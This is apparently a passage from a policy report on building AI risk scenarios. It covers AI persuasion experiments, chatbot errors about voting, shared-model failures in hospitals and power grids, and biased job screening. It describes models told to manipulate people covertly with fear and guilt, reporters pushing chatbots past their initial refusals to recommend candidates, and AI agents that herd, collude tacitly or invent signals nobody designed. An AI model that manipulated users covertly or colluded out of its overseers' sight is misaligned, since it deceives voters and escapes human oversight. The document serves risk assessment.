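In the policy experiments, participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100. A third of them then read one-sided arguments on cards. The others talked to the model for at least five turns while it argued for one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they gave it the same covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone. Participants then rated the policy again, and could sign a petition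 or donate part of a bonus.

Talking to the model was more likely than reading the cards to strengthen people's views, reverse them or get them to sign. The researchers found no significant difference in donations. Instructing the model to manipulate people raised the share of its responses containing manipulative techniques from 8.8% to 30.3%, but made no significant difference to how often it changed people's views on policy questions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief.

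This affects the first barrier in the scenario, because a provider that searched its customers' conversations for threats and appeals to guilt would probably miss a campaign that relied on polite, well-chosen arguments. The results from India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a provider should be careful about applying a test from one EU country to another.

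Akbulut and colleagues report effects as odds ratios, which a scenario writer cannot use without knowing the starting rate. An odds ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1% to about 2% or from 33% to 50%.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Their most persuasive set-up moved opinion by nearly 16 points on a 100-point scale. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

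In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues ran experiments during real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies found for video advertisements. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the models moved voters who favoured the other side by around 10 points.

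Both studies found that the models persuaded mainly by offering facts and evidence, though some of the claims were false. David Rand, a co-author of both, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that models persuade because they produce factual claims and explain them clearly. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, and contrast it with persuasion that is open about its goals. By that definition, the consultancy's app is manipulative even if every fact it offers is true, because it hides which side it is promoting.

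### From a change of mind to a change of result

These effects are changes in how strongly people prefer a candidate, not changes in vote share. If a Trump supporter's preference for Harris rises from 10 points to 14, that person still votes for Trump. A 3.9-point average could mean that almost everyone moved slightly and nobody switched, or that a few people near the middle changed sides.

The participants had also agreed to take part and finish the conversation. A real app has to attract users and hold their attention while they hear opposing arguments from rival parties, friends and newspapers. The effect also fades. Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly two-fifths of it remained a month later.

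Suppose the consultancy's app attracts 500,000 people, or 1% of voters, and 40% of them, or 200,000, have a long political conversation with it. If 3% of those 200,000 decide to switch to the client's party, that is 6,000 people. If 40% of the 6,000 stick with the decision until election day, the party gains 2,400 votes. The rival party loses the same number, so the margin changes by 4,800. Only the last percentage comes from an experiment, which measured opinions rather than votes.

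The number of users is the most important unknown. With 50,000 users the margin changes by 480 votes, and with 5 million it changes by 48,000. Persuasion experiments cannot show which figure is more likely, because the researchers recruit the participants themselves.

The baseline is just as important. Without the model, the consultancy would have spent its money on something else, probably advertisements. If an advertisement had a quarter of the effect of a conversation but reached four times as many people for the same money, the model would have added nothing to the campaign's power. A provider should therefore ask how much its model changes the cost of a persuasive conversation, as well as how persuasive the model is.

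After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) wrote in *Inside AI's election news diet* that AI had not decided many votes, which they called an uncontroversial early verdict. This fits the calculation above but is weak evidence about covert campaigns, because a successful one might still be secret a week after the vote.

### The wrong-answer scenario

AI Democracy Projects (2024) has already raised the idea that chatbots could damage an election without any campaign. It tested chatbots' answers to voters and warned of hundreds of small mistakes and misconceptions. It worried more about voters giving up because the whole process seems complicated and contradictory than about any single error.

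An exposure scenario for this harm can start from two measurements made before the 2026 midterms. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In it, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) covers a test of seven AI services for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. NPR brought this finding to a wide audience in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

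| Step | Rate | People remaining | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in the election | – | 50,000,000 | Chosen for the example |
| Use AI to learn about candidates or issues | 21% | 10,500,000 | Measured in a US poll, and includes people who only planned to |
| Also ask how to vote | 30% | 3,150,000 | Assumed |
| Get a wrong or outdated answer | 14% | 441,000 | Measured by testing answers, not by following voters |
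| Do not vote, or cast an invalid vote, as a result | 5% | 22,050 | Assumed |

The estimate of about 22,000 lost votes is less precise than it looks because it depends on two guesses. Even the measured figures do not exactly match the quantities they stand for in the table. People who read up on a candidate may not ask about polling stations, and a 14% error rate across answers does not mean that each voter has a 14% chance of being misled. If errors were independent, a voter who asked three questions would have a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

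### Replacing the guesses

The AP-NORC poll can replace one of the guesses. It also found that 12% of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. This figure raises the estimate from 3.15 million people to 6 million, which gives about 42,000 lost votes.

The Pew Research Center found lower use. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that only 8% of US adults told Pew in October that they were using chatbots for election information. Of those, 40% had asked about registration, polling places or postal voting, according to Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, a Korean article on the same survey. That is 3.2% of all adults. By contrast, Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, mention a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information.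 Much of the gap probably comes from wording. Pew asked about chatbots and current use, while AP-NORC asked about AI in general and included plans. Many people also read AI answers at the top of a search page without thinking of this as using a chatbot.

The error rate also depends on which errors are counted and what voters ask. Innovating for the Public Good judged that only 5.9% of the answers could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, which found that most answers on when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time. Chatbots make more errors on broader questions. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 36% of answers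 about elections contained a factual error, though a mistake about a candidate's career, for example, would not stop anyone from voting.

Error rates also vary between chatbots. In Gardner's figures, Claude was wrong or outdated on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had tested Claude partly through its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the non-profit had also checked the web version and found similar results. An average over seven services describes the risk to voters only if they use all seven equally, so a provider should use its own product's error rate.

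The table below changes the original calculation one assumption at a time, except in the last two rows.

| Assumption | Lost votes |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 22,050 |
| 12% of voters ask how to vote (AP-NORC) | 42,000 |
| 3.2% of voters ask how to vote (Pew) | 11,200 |
| One answer in ten is wrong | 15,750 |
| One answer in three is wrong | 52,500 |
| Only the 5.9% of answers that could mislead a voter count | 9,300 |
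| 1% of misinformed people lose their vote | 4,410 |
| 20% of misinformed people lose their vote | 88,200 |
| Low values together: 3.2%, 5.9% and 1% | 940 |
| High values together: 12%, 14% and 20% | 168,000 |

The combined estimates differ by a factor of almost 180. The largest source of this difference is the share of misinformed people who lose their vote, and none of these studies has data on it. This share also depends on which errors the calculation counts. People who received an answer that could mislead them are more likely to lose their vote than people who received an outdated answer of any kind. A writer who lowers the error rate by counting only potentially misleading answers should therefore raise the 5% or explain why it stays the same.

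All of these totals include votes that would have been lost even without chatbots. If websites and search engines would have given the same people wrong answers 4% of the time, the original estimate falls to 15,750 additional lost votes. Lee notes a Pew finding that 71% of those who used chatbots for election information were checking something they had heard or read elsewhere. This suggests that voters may miss a chatbot's errors, because those already using it to check one source may not check its answer against another.

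A provider can fill some of these gaps by using its own records to estimate how many people in a country ask its model about voting, which no opinion poll can do as well. The AI Office discussed this type of evidence with the Code's signatories on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. But the records cover only the conversations, so they cannot show which users lost their vote.

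### Answers that leave something out

A scenario that counts only false statements may miss omissions, which are a growing part of the problem. The States United Democracy Center, a US non-profit, tested nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI between autumn 2025 and winter 2026. Lee reports that factual errors had fallen to zero, but that ChatGPT left out the list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. The services also directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time (States United, 2026).

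An incomplete answer can prevent someone's vote from being counted, just as a false one can. For example, a chatbot may correctly explain how to return a postal ballot but not mention that the envelope needs a signature, and the voter may then return an invalid ballot. The fourth step in the calculation should therefore be "get an answer that is wrong or lacks something the voter needs".

Refusals raise the same issue. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish-language questions about voting got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A refusal that links to the electoral authority does little harm, but one that points to no other source may discourage a voter. The EU has 24 official languages, so a provider that tests only in English could miss most of the problem.

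### When the errors cluster

The calculation so far spreads the errors evenly, at 882 lost votes in each of the 25 regions, but real errors are likely to cluster. In the United States, voting rules differ between states and often between counties, and they change between elections, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism, points out in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026). If a region moves its postal voting deadline and a chatbot still gives the old one, nearly everyone there who asks it will get the same wrong answer.

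In the extreme case, a region's answers are either all right or all wrong, with a 14% chance that they are all wrong. The expected national total is still 22,050 lost votes, but on average three or four regions would lose 6,300 votes each and the others none, instead of every region losing 882.

Suppose a party wins one of the affected regions by 1,000 votes. If the errors had been spread evenly, the 882 lost votes could not have changed the result, even if all of them belonged to the runner-up. With 6,300 lost votes, the result changes if 60% belonged to the runner-up and 40% to the winner, because the runner-up then loses 1,260 more votes than the winner. If the lost votes divide equally, the winner stays the same, although 6,300 people have still lost their vote. An uneven split is quite possible because chatbot users are not typical voters. Lee notes that in the Pew survey, 11% of adults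 under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults.

Switching to another chatbot may not help, because two chatbots that read the same bad page can give the same wrong date. Schaul and Duncan describe a *Washington Post* test of more than 3,000 AI-written voter guides, covering every US county. Many of the mistakes came from websites that seemed to contain AI-generated errors.

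Clustering also affects how a provider should test its model. A national average error rate of 14% could mean that every region gets some wrong answers or that a few regions get only wrong answers, so the provider should report the worst region's rate as well as the average. ISD chose ten states for its test partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change. This is a sensible way to find clusters, but the average across such states would probably overstate the national error rate.

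The one advantage of clustering is that it makes the harm easier to measure. If chatbots gave the wrong postal deadline in one region and the right one next door, officials could compare how many ballots arrived late in each. An extra 6,300 late ballots would be hard to miss. The comparison would also give researchers their first real estimate of the share of misinformed people who lose their vote, which is the least well-supported number in the calculation.

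### Comparing the two scenarios

With the original assumptions, wrong answers cause 22,050 people to lose their vote, while the campaign changes the votes of 2,400. The campaign moves the national margin by 4,800 votes, and wrong answers move it by 4,410 if the lost votes split 60 to 40. A provider that looked only at the election result would therefore consider the two risks about equal and miss that wrong answers do far more harm to the right to vote, so it should report both the change in the margin and the number of people affected.

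The remedies have little in common. Closing the consultancy's account stops its app, although the consultancy may open another account. Correcting wrong answers requires better data. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now included US registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles them with election officials. A provider could estimate the benefit of such a change by running the same test before and after it. The provider would need equivalent sources in every member state to cover EU elections.

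Some cases fall between the scenarios. Bot Mutiny describes how NPR reporters asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York. All five declined at first, but after two or three more prompts, four gave lists of candidates to the reporters' invented voters, one liberal and one conservative. A slight slant in such lists would push votes in one direction as a campaign would, even though nobody ran one.

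In the AP-NORC poll, 10% of adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for, which would be 5 million people in the invented election. If a slant changed the vote of one in 1,000 of them, it would change 5,000 votes, more than twice the campaign's total. Anthropic told NPR that requests about whom or what to vote for made up only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude in one week of September. That figure is consistent with the poll, because a person may have hundreds of conversations and ask about the election in only one.

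### What election stress tests cover

EU regulators have already used invented emergencies to test how prepared platforms and search engines that must assess risks under the Digital Services Act are for elections. In April 2024, about six weeks before the European Parliament elections, the European Commission held a stress test with platforms, national regulators and civil society organisations. In January 2025, Germany's Federal Network Agency held another with the Commission before the country's federal election. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft, Snapchat, TikTok and X took part.

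The scenarios were fictional and concerned attempts to manipulate voters or interfere with the election. Participants had to explain how they would respond and whom they would contact. The organisers announced the exercises and their purpose, but held them in private and did not publish a score for each platform. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how well any company did, or reuse the scenarios to test a chatbot.

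These exercises suit the campaign scenario well, particularly when the consultancy's material circulates on social media. They are much less useful when chatbots give voters wrong answers, because there are no coordinated accounts or fake videos for a team to find. They also leave out some companies whose chatbots answer voters' questions, because those companies fall outside the Digital Services Act.

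The format does not require an attacker, so regulators could easily add an exercise without one. In such an exercise, an electoral authority might discover ten days before the postal voting deadline that three chatbots are giving last year's date in one region. The organisers could ask each provider how long it would take to correct the answer in every language and every app built on its model, and ask the authority how it would warn the public.

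They should also ask about people who have already received the wrong date. If questions arrive at a steady rate over the 30 days before the deadline, a correction ten days before the deadline would prevent about a third of the 6,300 lost votes, or 2,100. To save many of the other 4,200, the provider would have to contact the people it had misinformed, and few providers would think to prepare for that without a rehearsal.

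## A worked scenario for critical infrastructure

Two recent disasters show how infrastructure can fail on a large scale without an attacker. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was a common-cause failure, in which several systems fail together because they depend on the same thing. The Iberian blackout of April 2025 was a cascade, in which one failure causes others. General-purpose AI caused neither, but a scenario about a widely used model can borrow from both.

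### The CrowdStrike outage and the Iberian blackout

CrowdStrike sells security software that detects attacks on organisations' computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a routine update to help the software recognise new attack techniques, and Windows computers that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the update 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). This protected computers that had not yet received the update, but many of those that had crashed needed repair by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

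The mistake was a small mismatch. The update required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier updates of the same type had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software had never tried to read it. The program that checked updates before release missed the problem because it was built on the wrong assumption that all 21 were there. CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind, but it did not release this type of update in stages. The faulty file was separate from the AI that CrowdStrike uses to detect attacks.

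Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was widespread because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. A model provider that judges its importance by market share can realize too late how much damage its own failure would cause, since a tiny fraction of its customers may include most of a region's hospitals.

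The Iberian blackout began with rising voltage. Power grids keep voltage down partly by absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. On 28 April 2025, Spanish and French grid operators calmed a series of oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing the flow between the two countries. This worked, but it also raised the voltage, which stayed within the permitted range. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), from the association of Europe's transmission system operators, gives the sequence that followed:

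- **12:32:57.** Wind and solar plants in Granada disconnect, removing 355 megawatts (MW).
- **12:33:16.** Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW.
- **12:33:17.** Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW.
- **12:33:19.** Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of the European grid.
- **12:33:21.** The alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco disconnect.

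Plants disconnect to protect their equipment from high voltage. But some of these plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection pushed the voltage higher and caused more plants to disconnect. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that Spain had lost about 2,500 MW of generation by 12:33:18. Spain then lost its entire load, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW, about ten times the lost generation. Restoring supply took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

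ENTSO-E's experts found no single cause, and the chair of its board said nothing in the findings pointed to a cyberattack, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. Some conventional generators did not meet the requirements for controlling voltage, and many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the system's needs.

Other parts contributed while working as intended. Many renewable plants kept a fixed ratio between useful and reactive power, as the rules required, and so could not respond to the voltage. During the oscillations, operators had disconnected some of the equipment that absorbs reactive power because the voltage was too low. They switched this equipment by hand, so they had no time to reconnect it when the voltage shot up. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but that could not stop a blackout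 caused by overvoltage.

### Looking for unsafe control

A fault tree for the blackout would have to list the failures that led to it, so it would be poorly suited to causes in which no part failed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such causes. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a matter of control: accidents happen when nobody keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken.

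One example comes from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the rental cars on board. Although the ferries and the devices had all worked as designed, the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

STPA has four steps. The example is set in an invented region with ten hospitals. When an emergency department fills up, its duty manager sends ambulances to another hospital. All ten managers use an app built on the same general-purpose model for advice on where to send the ambulances.

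**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people concerned consider unacceptable, such as patients dying while they wait for emergency care. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. In this scenario, the hazard is that more patients are on their way to a hospital than it can treat. The hazard should not name a faulty part. An analyst who wrote "the model gives wrong advice" would look only for wrong advice and miss the harm that correct advice can do. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint, which is that the number of patients on their way to a hospital must not exceed its free places.

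The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who can direct whom and what information comes back. In this region, the health authority sets the rules for diverting ambulances, the managers direct the crews, and each hospital publishes its number of free places every 30 minutes. Every controller, human or machine, acts on the information it has about what it controls, and this can be wrong if feedback is late or missing. The model only gives advice, but if managers almost always follow that advice, the analyst should treat the model as a controller too.

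Leveson and Thomas note that the drawing alone sometimes exposes a flaw. This one shows that no manager can see where the other nine are sending patients. The Spanish grid had a similar gap. According to pv magazine, its operators had no real-time view of the difference between the reactive power the system needed and what generators supplied.

**Unsafe control actions.** Analysts usually check each instruction in the drawing for four ways it could create a hazard. The table shows these checks for the instruction "send this ambulance to another hospital".

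| How the instruction can be unsafe | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | A full hospital keeps accepting ambulances |
| Somebody gives it when it creates a hazard | A manager sends patients to a hospital whose free places other managers are already filling |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The ambulance is already at the door when the manager redirects it |
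| It stops too soon or continues too long | A manager keeps sending patients to a hospital that has since filled up |

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why someone would give an unsafe instruction. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, applies this step to the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999. As the lander's legs unfolded, their vibration produced a signal that looked like touchdown. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

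The same reasoning produces a scenario for the hospitals. On a hot evening, nine of them are full and the tenth has 30 free places. Within 20 minutes, all nine managers ask the model for advice. It recommends the tenth hospital to each of them, and each sends ten ambulances there. Ninety patients arrive and 60 have to wait outside. If each waits two hours, the region loses 120 ambulance-hours, and other people who need an ambulance wait longer. Ambulance-hours lost are a suitable endpoint because ambulance services can measure them.

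No part failed in this scenario. The bed count was accurate when the hospital published it, the model chose the best hospital from the information it had, and the managers followed the rules. A provider that tested the model on any one of the nine questions would mark the answer correct. A more accurate model could make the crowding worse, because it would pick the same "best" hospital more reliably.

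The baseline is what the managers did before they had the app. Some would have chosen the nearest hospital and others a hospital where they knew a colleague, so patients would have been more spread out. If managers gave up these habits only because a new model was good enough to trust, the risk may also count as specific to advanced capabilities.

The remedy is better feedback. The app's developer could subtract patients already on their way from each hospital's free places, or the health authority could appoint one coordinator for all ten hospitals. The model provider can't do either alone, but it can use its documentation to warn developers about the problem.

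Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many others. Leveson developed STPA, so independent comparisons would carry more weight. Touzet and colleagues include it among the tools that AI developers could adapt. STPA's main practical limits here are that a provider unfamiliar with how hospitals divert ambulances can't draw the control structure without the hospitals' help, and that the finished analysis contains no probabilities.

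### Why shared dependence matters

Probability is easier to discuss with a simpler event, such as a hospital having to close its emergency department for a day. Suppose each of the ten hospitals has a 1% chance of this in any year, and that the closures are independent. There are 252 ways to choose five hospitals out of ten. The chance that exactly five close in the same year is therefore:

252 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.000000024

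Including the chance of six or more hardly changes the probability, which is about 2 in 100 million. On average, a region would have such a year about once in 41 million years.

Now suppose that a tenth of each hospital's risk comes from the shared model. Each hospital still has a yearly risk of about 1%, but 0.1 percentage points of that now come from an event that closes all ten at once. Such an event happens about once in 1,000 years, which is roughly 40,000 times as often as five or more hospitals would close if the causes were independent. Looking at the risk for any one hospital would not reveal this.

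The comparison understates the problem. Five independent closures in one year would probably fall on different days, so neighbouring hospitals could take the patients. But a failure of the shared model closes all ten hospitals on the same day, so none of them can take the others' patients.

The calculation assumes that a failure of the model closes every hospital. In practice, some would stay open by using telephones and paper. The next table keeps each hospital's risk from the model at 0.1% a year, but changes how that risk arises. It counts only closures that the model causes, and assumes that each hospital stays open or closes independently of the others.

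| When the model fails | Serious model failures | Five or more hospitals close |
|---|---|---|
| Every hospital closes | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Each hospital has a 50% chance of closing | Once in 500 years | About once in 800 years |
| Each hospital has a 20% chance of closing | Once in 200 years | About once in 6,100 years |

If the model fails twice as often, a backup that works half the time only offsets the increase. Backups may also fail together, for example if every hospital stores its telephone list in the same app.

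The weakest number is the share of the risk that comes from the model, one tenth, which was chosen for the example. There is no long record of hospitals closing because of a shared AI model to estimate it from. Online services go down far more often than once in 1,000 years, so the figure makes sense only if hospitals can stay open through nearly all of those outages. A provider should try several values and explain which evidence would help it choose between them.

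The arithmetic also shows why sensible organisations can create this risk together. Suppose the model halves each hospital's other risks, from 1% to 0.5%. The model itself adds 0.1%, for a total of 0.6%. Every hospital is safer than before, and the region can expect six closures a century instead of ten. But the region now also has a 0.1% chance each year of losing all its emergency departments at once. No hospital has a reason to refuse the model, and only someone responsible for the whole region has a reason to worry about all the departments closing together.

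Splitting the ten hospitals evenly between two models would make partial closures more frequent but a total closure much rarer. If each model failed once in 1,000 years, five hospitals would close about once in 500 years and all ten about once in a million years. This works only if the models fail independently, which they may not if both run in the same data centre.

### When AI systems interact

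Using different AI systems protects against common-cause failure, but those systems can still cause problems when they respond to one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) studies these risks, including emergent behaviour, which is behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce from its parts. It presents two scenarios, one about a smart grid in which AI agents trade and manage electricity, and one about social welfare.

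The smart grid scenario contains four patterns:

- **Herding.** Trading agents act alike and make the market more volatile.
- **Tacit collusion.** Agents behave like a cartel without any explicit agreement.
- **Chaotic markets.** Different types of agents interact in ways that make the market erratic.
- **Emergent communication.** Agents develop ways of signalling to one another that nobody designed.

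The tenth hospital was a case of herding, which could take a simple form on a power grid. Suppose that 200,000 households let an AI agent decide when to charge a home battery, and every agent waits for the cheapest hour. If each battery draws 5 kilowatts, demand jumps within moments by 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. This happens even though each agent has done its job and saved its household money.

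The Iberian investigation gives some reason to take this seriously, although AI agents were not involved. ENTSO-E found that when certain generators changed their output quickly, the voltage also changed quickly, sometimes as much as it does when operators switch equipment on or off. Faster automated trading could produce more of these sudden changes unless market rules limit how fast plants may respond.

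The chaotic-market pattern arises between agents that differ, so a regulator might not prevent it by requiring companies to use several models, though this would reduce the danger of a simultaneous outage and perhaps of herding. The provider of one model would also have trouble finding the problem in its own tests, since the other agents belong to competitors.

The welfare scenario concerns implicit social scoring, which emerges from interactions between agents and so could take shape without anyone deciding to create it. The scenario shows that the approach also applies to infrastructure that consists mainly of decisions about people.

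Darius and colleagues describe their work as exploratory, and it is best used to generate scenarios, not rank them. They also devised Agentology, a set of diagrams that show how agents interact. A writer could use their patterns as prompts in the last step of STPA, asking whether each pair of controllers might copy, provoke or signal each other.

### Assuming the shock

A stress test examines how well organisations would cope if something severe happened. It avoids the hardest estimates, which are how likely the event is and who would cause it. Bank supervisors have used the method for years. They describe a deep recession, with figures for unemployment and house prices, and each bank calculates its losses and whether it would have enough capital left. The election exercises under the Digital Services Act used a similar format, but their scenarios included an attacker.

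For the hospitals, the organisers could assume that the model becomes unavailable at 6 p.m. on a busy Friday and stays down for six hours. Deciding where to send an ambulance takes a manager three minutes with the model and 12 by telephone. If each hospital has ten ambulances an hour to redirect, its manager can deal with only five an hour by telephone, and after six hours 30 crews per hospital will have had to wait or guess.

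Each hospital's plan for this is to call in a second manager from a regional pool. Any hospital that tested its plan alone would pass. But the pool has only four people, so when all ten hospitals call at once, six get nobody, and the backlog across the region reaches 180 ambulances. A test has to include all the hospitals on the same evening to reveal the shortage.

A second version should assume that the model stays available but gives poor advice. CrowdStrike's customers knew at once that something was wrong because their computers crashed. A model that sends patients to slightly unsuitable hospitals produces no such signal. The organisers could feed realistic bad advice into a simulation, measure how long it takes anyone to notice, and check whether the first hospital to notice can warn the others.

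Stress tests have two main weaknesses. First, the result depends on how severe a shock the organisers choose, and organisations that help choose it may prefer one they can survive. Second, a test estimates only the harm that would follow if the shock occurred. The Code also asks for a probability, so a provider that uses a stress test still has to explain how plausible the shock is.

### What financial supervisors have done about AI

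The financial sector has the most experience with stress tests but has only begun to consider applying them to AI. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar AI models might take similar positions and make a market shock worse. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the largest economies, published a report on how authorities could monitor AI use, including firms' dependence on a few suppliers.

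In January 2026, the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that regulators were not doing enough about AI in financial services. The committee found that neither the Bank of England nor the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct, ran cyber or market stress tests specific to AI, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the committee urged both to start running such tests so that firms could prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems.

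The committee was worried about two shocks. FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis* reports the committee's warning that AI trading systems could increase herd behaviour, with many firms making similar automated decisions in a crisis. The committee also thought firms relied too heavily on a few US technology companies for essential services. Since 2024 the UK has been able to supervise such suppliers directly by designating them "critical third parties", but by January 2026 it had not designated any major AI or cloud provider. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* lists such designations among the committee's recommendations.

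On 16 April 2026, the committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury agreed that adopting AI safely offers significant opportunities to consumers and the economy.

The two shocks need different tests. For the loss of a supplier, supervisors could ask every bank to work without a named model for two days, much as in the hospital exercise. A test for herd behaviour needs at least two rounds. In the first, supervisors announce a fall in prices and each firm reports what its systems would buy or sell. The supervisors then add up the orders, estimate their effect on prices and send the new prices to the firms. If the second round produces still more selling, the firms' responses are making the shock worse.

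The Bank of England ran a two-round exercise of this sort with about 50 financial firms in 2023 and 2024, using a market shock unrelated to AI. An AI version would be harder because a firm may not know in advance what its systems would do, so it would have to run them on the scenario's invented prices instead of asking its managers.

### What each organisation can know

A model provider cannot write an infrastructure scenario from its own records. The table applies this to the ten hospitals.

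| Question | Model provider | Hospital | Health authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many hospitals depend on the model? | Knows its direct customers, but may not see those that use another company's app | Knows only about itself, and may not know which model its app uses | Can require all hospitals to report |
| What do staff do with the advice? | May see the questions and answers, but not the decisions | Can check its own decisions | Can compare decisions across hospitals |
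| How long can work continue without the model? | Does not know | Knows if it has practised | Can test all hospitals together |
| When will the model change? | Knows | Knows if the provider or app developer gives notice | Can require notice |

Even after a disaster, suppliers mostly have data on machines, not on the services that depend on them. CrowdStrike could count how many of its installations had reconnected, and Microsoft could estimate how many devices had crashed, but neither figure shows how many operations hospitals postponed.

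Regulators can collect this information, though not always quickly. The experts who investigated the Iberian blackout had a legal mandate, but ENTSO-E reports that they had significant difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution companies and generators. This slowed the investigation, and some information was still missing in October 2025. It would be better to collect data on dependence before anything goes wrong. There is a precedent in finance, where the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. If the register also named the model behind each product, supervisors could see when banks with different suppliers depended on the same model.

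A provider can still ask business customers whether they use the model in critical infrastructure and whether they have a tested alternative, and require app developers to ask their own customers the same questions. It can also offer a practice mode that makes the model appear unavailable. If it doesn't know how many hospitals depend on its model, it should give a range in the scenario and name the organisation that could narrow it.

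The provider also controls updates. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing updates of the faulty type in stages and let customers choose when and where to install them. A model provider could likewise give a new version to one hospital first and keep the old one available to the others. That would catch a version that crashed or gave obviously bad advice, but not herding, because one hospital using the new version would send its ten ambulances to the tenth hospital, which has room for them. The overcrowding would appear only once four of the nine full hospitals used the new version and sent 40 ambulances to 30 places. The provider and the health authority should therefore simulate all ten hospitals using the new version before the hospitals get it.

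## A worked scenario for fundamental rights

In this invented example, five large employers screen job applications with tools built on the same general-purpose AI model. Over a year, one million people who are qualified for the work apply to all five. The model scores each application out of 100, and anyone who scores below 70 gets a rejection. The model gives slightly lower scores to people who graduated long ago, partly because their CVs mention older software and job titles. A 52-year-old bookkeeper scores 68 at the first employer and about the same at the other four.

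Nobody intends this outcome. The companies that built the tools chose a reasonable cut-off, and recruiters never see the applications that fall below it. A single rejection is a minor harm that most job seekers experience, but the pattern of rejections is a serious harm that no employer can see in its own records. Because discrimination is not on the Code's compulsory list, a provider could easily overlook this scenario.

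### The same average, a very different harm

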